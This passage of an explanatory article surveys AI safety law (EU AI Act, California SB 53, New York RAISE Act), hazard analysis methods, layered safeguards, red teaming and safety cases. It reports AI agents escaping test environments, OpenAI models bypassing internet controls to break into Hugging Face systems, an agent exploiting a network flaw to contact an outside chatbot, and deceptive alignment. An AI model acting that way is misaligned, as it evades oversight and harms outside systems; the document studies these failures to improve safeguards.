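Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design their systems so that the people in charge can understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. A detailed description of an override button in the file wouldn't show that anyone uses it. Logs showing that recruiters accepted 998 of 1,000 rankings within five seconds each would cast doubt on the oversight described in the file.

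Other articles cover data quality, instructions for the organisations that use the AI system, and accuracy and security. Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures that must cover design, testing, data, incident reports, record-keeping and who is accountable for each task. The 2026 amendment lets companies scale their quality management system to their size, but they must still meet the degree of rigour that the Act requires.

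For most stand-alone systems, no outside body will check the file before launch. According to the amendment's preamble, only biometric systems on the stand-alone list currently involve outside assessors. Other developers assess their own systems and sign a declaration that they comply. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, they must keep the technical documentation, quality management documents and declaration available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

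### Logs can disappear much sooner

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* requires developers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Taylor Wessing's summary gives the period simply as six months and wrongly places it in Article 12. The duty covers only logs under the developer's control, and an employer that runs the software on its own computers may hold them instead.

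The difference between six months and ten years could matter a great deal. Suppose the tool rejects an applicant in January and she first suspects discrimination in September. The developer would still have the file on how it designed and tested the tool, but the log of what the tool did with her application might be gone. Even if she successfully argued that six months was too short for recruitment software, that wouldn't restore the log.

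### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU presumption but outside SB 53. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

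A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The company must review it every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Failing to follow the framework can itself violate the statute.

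Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The EU model report, by comparison, is due only when a model goes on the market.

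SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including attacks with biological weapons and models escaping their developers' control. This narrow definition would not cover a case like the Raines'.

Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 defines incidents involving model theft more narrowly than the EU Code does. It requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, while the EU Code requires developers to report the theft itself within five days. SB 53 also expressly covers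 a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must describe the type of material they removed, justify the removal and keep the unredacted information for five years. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

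### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, the act applies to large frontier developers and requires them to publish a safety framework.

The main difference is that New York will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California usually allows 15 days. A developer covered by both laws may have to report to New York while it is still working out what happened, and its report to California could include facts missing from the first. It would need to date both reports and record what it knew when it filed each one.

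A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The Attorney General will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 set the limits at $10 million and $30 million.

### What NIST and ISO add

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account. Two documents can help them organise their records.

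The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It is voluntary and groups the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies and responsibilities, so release approvals and named safety managers belong here.
- **Map** covers the system's purpose and setting, and the people it could harm. The risk assessment starts here.
- **Measure** covers tests and monitoring, which produce test reports and operating logs.
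- **Manage** covers decisions about the risks, including changes to safeguards and responses to incidents.

NIST does not certify companies under this framework, so a reader would have to check a company's claim to follow it against the records.

*ISO/IEC 42001*, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It calls for similar records: risk assessments, assessments of effects on people and society, internal audits and reviews by senior management. The organisation must also list the controls it has chosen and justify leaving others out. An outside body can audit all this and certify the organisation.

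The certificate applies to the management system. Auditors check whether the organisation has suitable procedures and follows them, usually by looking at a sample of its work. The standard sets no pass mark for a model's behaviour. Suppose a company finds in testing that its self-harm detector misses 8 percent of risky conversations, and decides through its normal procedure that this is acceptable. It could still earn a certificate, because the auditors would examine how it reached the decision and wouldn't necessarily test the detector themselves. The certificate might also cover only one department, and the company might release a new model the week after the audit.

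The certificate also does not prove compliance with the AI Act. The Act gives a presumption of conformity to companies that follow European "harmonised standards", to the extent that those standards cover the duty in question. An international standard does not automatically become a harmonised standard.

### What companies file, publish and keep

| Regime | Filed with an authority | Published | Kept for inspection |
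|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk (under the Code) | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Model file for 10 years; incident records for 5 |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Serious incident reports | A short entry in an EU database for most stand-alone systems | Technical and quality files for 10 years; logs for at least 6 months |
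| California, SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Framework; a report for each new model | Unredacted versions for 5 years |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incident reports | Framework | Material behind the published documents |
| NIST framework | Nothing | Nothing required | Whatever the company chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nothing; auditors see the records | Nothing about a particular model | Records of the management system |

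EU officials receive much more detail about a frontier model than the public does. The law protects the confidentiality of what they receive, and the Code requires public summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risk. California always requires large developers to publish a framework, but lets them choose how much detail to include in their summaries of test results. A California report might therefore omit how often a particular safeguard failed in testing, even if the confidential EU model report includes the full result.

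## How are gaps in the safeguards found before release?

The laws described so far require companies to assess risks and test safeguards, but mostly leave the method to them. Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries have worked on the same problem for decades, and AI companies can borrow from them. The procedure comes down to six steps:

1. Define the use and the users. These include people the company did not plan for, such as children using a chatbot for adults.
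2. List the foreseeable harms, drawing on complaints, incidents at other companies, staff concerns and hazard analysis.
3. Next to each harm, write down the safeguards that should prevent, detect or limit it.
4. Give each safeguard an owner, meaning a named person with the power to change it, and a test.
5. Look for shared points of failure, such as two safeguards that run on the same AI model.
6. For each gap, fix it, restrict the use of the system, or accept the risk in writing.

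After four steps, an invented chatbot company might have a list like this:

| Foreseeable harm | Safeguard | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user describes a suicide plan in one message | Content filter | Head of detection | 2,000 labelled messages for each version |
| A user's distress builds up over weeks | Weekly count of flagged messages | Nobody | None |
| A user plans to attack a classmate | None | Nobody | None |

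The last two rows are gaps. The company has no safeguard against the planned attack. The weekly count may work well, but nobody can show that it does.

The column for owners is hard to fill in. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues explain that companies often use a chart showing, for each task, who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. Such charts usually cover broad tasks, such as preparing a safety analysis, and don't work well for AI, where one company may supply the data, another the model and a third the finished product. It can then be hard to work out afterwards who should have noticed a problem.

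### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, analysts go through the parts of a system and ask how each could fail. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual steps. For the chatbot company's team of human reviewers, they might go like this:

1. List the functions. One is that reviewers open every serious alert within an hour.
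2. List the ways each function could fail, known as failure modes. For example, an alert might sit unread overnight.
3. Find the causes. The company may have too few reviewers at night.
4. Work out the effects. The immediate effect is a growing queue, but the wider effect is that a user in danger gets no help.
5. Score the severity, the likelihood and the difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores. With scores of 10, 6 and 4, the result is 240.
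6. Propose a remedy. If extra night shifts reduce the likelihood score to 2, the result falls to 80.

The result, called the risk priority number, helps a company decide what to deal with first, but it can mislead. A rare but deadly failure with scores of 10, 2 and 5 gets 100 points, the same as a frequent nuisance with scores of 4, 5 and 5. The scores are also judgements, and a manager under pressure to release a product can halve the total by changing a 6 to a 3. A useful record therefore shows who chose each score, why, and what it was before.

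For AI, some scores are little more than guesses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the method to "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the likelihood as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. There is no accident history from which to estimate the likelihood reliably.

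*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI with a table of twelve failure modes. For one of these, an AI agent taking unsafe actions, the listed causes include excessive permissions and having no way to undo a mistake. The warning signs include attempts to delete data, and the remedies include an independent check before each action. In a later review, an investigator can use the warning signs to work out which logs the company should have kept.

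The weakness of FMEA is that it examines parts one at a time. Pan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant for maintenance workers that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, so a technician follows the wrong steps even though no single part appears to have failed.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant for accidents like the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, one of several described in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). When the lander unfolded its legs, the sensors on them produced false signals. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software treated them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

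STPA treats safety as a problem of control. People and software give commands and receive feedback, and together they must keep the whole system out of dangerous states. The analysis has four steps.

Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as a user's death, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as a user being in danger and nobody responding. Analysts reverse the hazard to get a safety constraint, in this case that somebody must respond in time if a user is in danger. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses the same method to derive the constraint that a frontier AI model's safeguards and oversight must match or exceed its actual capabilities at all times.

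Next, the analysts draw a diagram of what each person and system controls. At the chatbot company, a safety manager decides how many reviewers to employ, the reviewers can pause a conversation, and monitoring software sends them alerts. The diagram also shows the feedback each one receives.

The third step is to identify how each command could be unsafe, which can happen in four ways: nobody gives the command when it is needed, somebody gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or not long enough. For example, a reviewer who can pause conversations might fail to pause a dangerous one, cut off a person in crisis who has nobody else to talk to, act three hours late, or end the pause before anyone has checked on the user. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list such cases even if another safeguard should prevent the harm, since that safeguard may fail too.

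Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe command might occur. For example, the manager's weekly report might show how many alerts the software sent but not how many the reviewers opened, so the manager believes the team is keeping up and doesn't hire anyone. The software, the reviewers and the report all work as intended, and the remedy is to add the number of opened alerts to the report. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for these explanations so that reviewers of the analysis can check whether any are missing.

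Leveson and Thomas say that in many comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so this assessment is not neutral. Some other evidence comes from a Google pilot cited in Mylius (2025), *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius also applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent that might leak a company's code, and found causes that a less structured analysis could miss, such as staff shutting the system down too late. Mylius reports that in 2025 the frontier developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic method of identifying hazards.

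Engineers developed both methods mainly for systems with a fixed design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI is different because developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and a company that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes. A hazard analysis may therefore be out of date within months. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, prompt, tool or policy and retesting whatever it affects.

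### When safeguards share a weakness

Suppose the chatbot company tests its safeguards on 10,000 simulated dangerous conversations, about as many as it expects each month. The content filter catches 90 percent and misses 1,000. A second monitor catches 80 percent when the company tests it alone. If the two fail independently, the monitor will catch 800 of the filter's 1,000 misses, and 200 dangerous conversations will get past both.

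But the monitor may share the filter's weakness, perhaps because the company trained both on the same examples. It might then catch only 10 percent of the filter's misses, which leaves 900 conversations undetected instead of 200. The separate test reports could look the same, because the monitor still scores 80 percent overall if it catches 7,900 of the conversations that the filter also catches, plus 100 that the filter misses.

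Now suppose an alert has no effect until a person reads it, and the reviewers can read 5,000 a month. The filter and the weaker monitor together produce 9,100 true alerts, so 4,100 go unread. Together with the 900 missed conversations, this leaves 5,000 users in danger without human attention.

Replacing the monitor with an independent one would not change that total. The safeguards would miss only 200 conversations, but reviewers would leave 4,800 of the 9,800 true alerts unread. Better detection would help only if the company hired more reviewers or could put the most urgent alerts first. If half of all alerts were false and reviewers opened them at random, they would reach only about 2,500 of the users in danger.

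| Gap | Records that would look fine | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor shares the filter's weakness | Separate test reports, showing 90 and 80 percent | A joint test report, with both results for each conversation |
| Reviewers cannot keep up | A design document that promises human review | Before release, a staffing plan next to a forecast of alerts; afterwards, a log of when reviewers opened each alert |

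After release, the 900 missed conversations would not appear in the alert log. To estimate how many there were, the company would have to read a sample of conversations that neither safeguard flagged.

Real safeguards can also have overlapping gaps. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent of the 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Both judges missed the same action 5.2 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 1.1 percent expected if their errors had been independent. When one judge was combined with a set of fixed rules, the two together missed only 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected from independent errors.

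Yang could not reliably separate two possible explanations. The more obvious one is that AI models resemble one another more than they resemble a list of rules. The other is that some actions are hard for any AI judge to assess. The study also did not test an attacker who adapted to the safeguards, so even the better combination might do worse against a determined attacker.

In Yang's study, one judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted referrals as successes or failures. In the chatbot example, nobody reads 45 percent of the true alerts, so it would be wrong to count those as successes. Yang also found that 50 of the 112 batches of requests to one judge went to a different version of the model than the one requested. For 36 of those batches, the only record of this was in the log kept for each request. Without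 that log, a company could attribute its test results to the wrong model.

Safeguards built separately can still fail together, a problem older than modern AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. *SAGE* (2026) lists training data, base models, policy definitions and infrastructure as things that can make AI safeguards fail together. A company can check its safeguards against that list before running any tests.

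The chance that all safeguards fail together can depend heavily on whether their failures are independent. Five safeguards that each fail 1 percent of the time will all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but could do so as often as once in a hundred if they share a weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point about layered approaches to AI safety in general. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying failure rates unless there is evidence that the failures are independent.

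### Red teaming and outside testing

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. They can find problems that no analyst thought to list. A good report of the results shows what the company knew about a weakness and when. Outside testers bring fresh ideas and have less reason to want the system to pass, although their independence varies.

The results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers can get past a model's safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 7 percent per attempt. Two reports on the same model could therefore give success rates of 7 percent and 50 percent, so readers need to know how many attempts each rate allows.

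Finding no gaps is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 percent, because at that rate there is about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of seeing no successes. This calculation only covers attempts like the ones the testers made.

A safeguard can perform very differently against different kinds of attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around two small, older models. One safeguard let through 3 percent of attacks under one type of test and 19 percent under another, although the second test used far less computation. Separate tests of the safeguards also suggested that together they would refuse 60 percent of harmless requests, but they actually refused 83 percent. These figures may not apply to newer models, but they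 are a good reason to test the whole system in the form people will use.

Red teaming can easily miss harm that builds up slowly. A tester who spends an afternoon trying to get forbidden answers behaves differently from a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night for months. Tests therefore need to include long conversations too, as Salmani and Lewis's results suggest. Even then, some problems may appear only in real use, like the unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's staff saw in an internal model in 2026.

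Testing can be dangerous. Pan and colleagues point to evaluations of AI hacking skills in which testers had reduced or switched off some of the usual safeguards, and agents got around the limits of the test environment or reached real systems. A plan for such a test therefore needs its own list of harms and safeguards, including a way to stop the test quickly.

Besides the details any test record needs, a useful red-team record would give the testers' expertise, their access and time, the number of attempts, and every failure they found. It would also show how the company responded to each failure and whether anyone repeated the test afterwards. On its own, the statement that "experts red-teamed the model" shows almost nothing. Some companies also ask reviewers to look for weaknesses in the written argument for releasing a system.

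### Fixing, restricting or accepting the risk

Once a company has found a gap, it has to decide what to do. The chatbot company could fix its review problem by hiring staff and ranking alerts by urgency. It could restrict the service by admitting fewer users until the reviewers can keep up. Or it could release the chatbot anyway and accept the risk.

A written acceptance should be specific enough to show that the person who signed it understood the problem, which "We accept some residual risk" would not do. A better note would say that reviewers are likely to leave about 4,100 true alerts unread each month, explain why the company considers this acceptable, and identify who made the decision. It would also give a date for reconsidering the decision and list events that would force an earlier review, such as a death or a sudden rise in alerts.

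Companies sometimes have to decide whether to release a model without a clear test result. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that new models might help someone make biological weapons. As a precaution, all three released their models with stronger security, tighter controls on use and real-time monitoring. A company in this position should record that its tests were inconclusive. Recording that they had found a danger, or had found none, would mislead anyone who later judged the decision.

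### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found problems with several safeguards.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's test car detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed its classification, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier movements. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, so the harm was foreseeable.

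The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. After that second, it still did not brake hard, because Uber had also designed it not to if braking could only reduce the force of a crash. The design relied on the human operator to step in.

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and emergency braking systems. Uber had designed these to be off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the car's speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

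The operator was the only remaining safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it until about a second before the impact. The NTSB identified her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing factors it cited included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak supervision of such tests.

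Uber had treated the operator as a safeguard, but the NTSB noted that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in automated systems. They watch less closely as the system becomes more reliable. About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. Ryan and colleagues warn more generally that an operator can take the blame for the behaviour of a system that other people designed.

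Each car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking Uber's phone rules. Uber kept records only when it found a violation, so it couldn't say how often it had made spot checks. Without that number, nobody could tell whether violations were rare or widespread. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

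An FMEA would probably have identified the risk of misclassifying a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software to delay braking, so STPA would have been more likely than an FMEA to expose the danger of making the software wait for a person who was relying on it. Even a simple list of safeguards for each harm would have shown that Uber had disabled Volvo's braking, limited its own braking and removed the second operator, weakening three protections for the same pedestrian.

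Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan or safety department, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. When Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. It had also put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that warned inattentive operators immediately. These changes show that solutions existed, but not how difficult they would have seemed before the crash.

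The NTSB's report doesn't decide who was legally at fault, and federal law bars using any part of it as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages over the accident. Anyone bringing such a lawsuit would need other evidence, such as the camera footage, the car's data and Uber's internal documents.

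## What does a safety case add to a file of test results?

A test result shows how a system behaved under certain conditions. A safety case explains in writing why such results mean the system is safe enough for real users. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an argument about outcomes. The developer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has to show that it is safe. A list of passed tests or good practices alone doesn't show this.

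The explanation matters most for rare disasters. In one illustration, Buhl and colleagues require the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below one in ten million. A developer who relied only on a clean record would need about 30 million years without such an event to be 95 percent confident of meeting that limit. So the developer has to reason from other facts, for example that the model lacks the skills to cause such an event or that safeguards would stop the model from causing one.

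### Claims, arguments and evidence

Lee and colleagues define three elements that many safety cases have. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. If a company claims that its software detects most users in crisis and cites a test on 2,000 conversations, it also needs an argument for why those conversations resemble the ones real users have.

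Suppose an invented company offers a chatbot to adults in the United States. It claims that when a user shows signs of an imminent suicide risk, a trained person joins the conversation within ten minutes at least 90 percent of the time. For this to be true, four smaller claims must hold:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects the risk | Test on 2,000 labelled conversations | 96 percent detected |
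| The alert reaches a reviewer | 5,000 trial alerts | 99.9 percent delivered |
| The reviewer responds within ten minutes | Drill with 500 alerts | 98 percent on time |
| The user is still there when the reviewer responds | None | Unknown |

Together, the three test reports suggest a success rate of about 94 percent (0.96 × 0.999 × 0.98), provided that each rate holds for the cases that got through the previous step. A folder with these reports would look complete, because the last row appears only when somebody asks what else must be true.

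Suppose the company later finds in its logs that 30 percent of these users close the app before the reviewer responds. The service then reaches only about 66 percent of users in crisis, and the claim is false. Engineers call a fact like this a defeater. To meet the 90 percent target, the company could lose no more than about 4 percent of users at this step. It could shorten the wait, ask users for a phone number, or make a more modest claim.

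The case should also state its assumptions. This one might assume that users write in English, that nobody changes the detection software, and that reviewers respond as quickly at night as they did in the drill on weekday afternoons. The company can then watch for signs that an assumption no longer holds, such as slow responses on Saturday nights.

Readers may still overlook the missing evidence in this format. If the company had claimed only that a reviewer responds to each detected crisis within ten minutes, it wouldn't have needed the last row. That claim might be true but would mean much less to a user. A reader therefore has to check what the claim covers before checking the evidence for it.

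### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Companies in other industries mostly showed that they had followed detailed design rules. Buhl and colleagues explain that accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because it did not encourage companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

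One of those accidents was the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. A public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore platforms, and British regulations made them compulsory in 1992. Safety cases also spread through military aviation. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing the argument as a diagram.

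Buhl and colleagues helped bring safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. They sketched a case that a model of that time was safe because it lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. They expected that developers of more dangerous models would have to argue instead that their safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could no longer argue inability for biological weapons, because their tests could not rule out the danger.

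At least 12 AI companies had safety frameworks by late 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but a safety case concerns one system rather than all of a company's models. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must do more than show that the company followed its framework. For example, if the framework allows the release of any model below a certain level of hacking skill, the safety case must also explain why models below that level are safe enough.

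Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, partly because the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. Most practitioners nevertheless consider the method effective.

### The debate in 2026

Feakins and colleagues critique how AI researchers and companies write about safety cases by comparing it with established safety engineering. They ran no experiment. Their main objection is that AI safety cases focus on the moment of release, when the developer in effect argues that a model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights only add to the evidence that it is safe.

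Feakins and colleagues also criticise safety cases that attach evidence to a claim without explaining the connection, and those that consider only catastrophes, which some researchers define as harms that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether the same fault in a model stops being a hazard just because it has hurt fewer people. That definition, like SB 53's, would leave out the harm in a case like the Raines'.

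They propose that work on the safety case start with a hazard analysis and continue until the company withdraws the system. The developer first tries to remove each hazard, then reduces the risk, and finally names a person to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. They illustrate the method with a diagram of an argument about two dangers, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction. Each branch covers development, release and the period afterwards. The diagram doesn't show that any actual model is safe.

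Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, some about AI and some about structured safety arguments in general, to find out how people build safety cases. They consider traditional methods insufficient on their own for systems that change as often as AI does. They also find that existing templates for AI cover isolated problems and that inconsistent terms make claims hard to compare. Two companies may both claim that a model is "robust" and mean different things.

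Lee and colleagues propose a classification of claims, arguments and evidence, with reusable templates for common problems. One such problem is that there may be no correct answers to test an AI system against. A developer might then argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This argument works only if somebody has measured how well those people or that software performed and decided how much risk is acceptable. Lee and colleagues also want to link claims to live measurements, so that a change in the system prompts a review of the case.

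Both papers argue that a safety case has to change with the system. Feakins and colleagues might ask the crisis chatbot's developer why it designed a service that makes people in danger wait up to ten minutes, while Lee and colleagues might ask what happens to the 96 percent detection figure when a supplier updates the underlying model. The developer needs to answer both questions. Neither paper shows that companies using its approach have fewer accidents.

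### How AI companies use safety cases

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026 by proposing them for training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

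The proposal followed a serious failure in July. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. This account comes from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report that also summarises the document OpenAI published on 18 November.

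That document, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into three stages:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | Training the model to behave as intended, filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Customers and the public | Training the model to behave as intended, filters, investigation of misuse |

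Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The document describes a general policy, so it is closer to a framework than to a safety case for a particular model.

The stages show why a safety case needs a defined scope. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model in their work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. An argument that the model is safe because it is isolated then no longer applies, even if the model hasn't changed.

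An incident on 20 September shows why it helps to divide a claim into steps. During training, an AI agent used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only after two and a half hours. A test of the monitoring software alone would have produced a fairly good result.

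OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to give the order, which a safety case would have to cover separately. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system now stops the job automatically, but a person may still have to decide what to do about other kinds of misbehaviour.

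### The Nimrod Review

Critics worry that people who write safety cases usually know which conclusion their employer wants. The best-known example involves the Nimrod, a British military surveillance plane. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod in the preceding years.

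The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, which was not a court proceeding, and published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for about 30 years, and that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise that missed serious fire dangers a careful analysis should have found. According to the review, BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and did not disclose those figures when it presented the work to the Ministry of Defence as complete.

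Haddon-Cave suggested the name "risk case" to encourage authors to look for danger. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm a decision. They cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases can distort developers' thinking and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence.

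Defenders of safety cases reply that an independent reviewer should challenge the argument and that the company should revise it when the facts change. OpenAI's September guidelines include both. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team must write a dissenting report on any weaknesses, with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and each can veto the training run.

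The guidelines also require tamper-proof records of what AI agents did and enough access for auditors to check the argument. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause all affected training. In September, OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice.

These rules address the right problem, but the dissenting author and the senior reviewers all work for OpenAI. Outside assessors may help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

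The Nimrod project also had an outside adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser, QinetiQ, had failed to examine and challenge the work properly. As with red teaming, the reviewer's objections and the developer's responses are therefore more useful evidence than the reviewer's name. If reviewers had objected to 20 training runs and the developer had changed nothing, an investigator would want to know why.

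### When a safety case has legal force

The operator of a British offshore platform may not run it until the regulator has accepted its safety case, and must then follow the case and keep it up to date. Licences for British nuclear sites also require safety cases. Acceptance means that the regulator is satisfied with the operator's demonstration of safety, but the operator remains responsible for the site and can still be prosecuted or sued if it proves dangerous.

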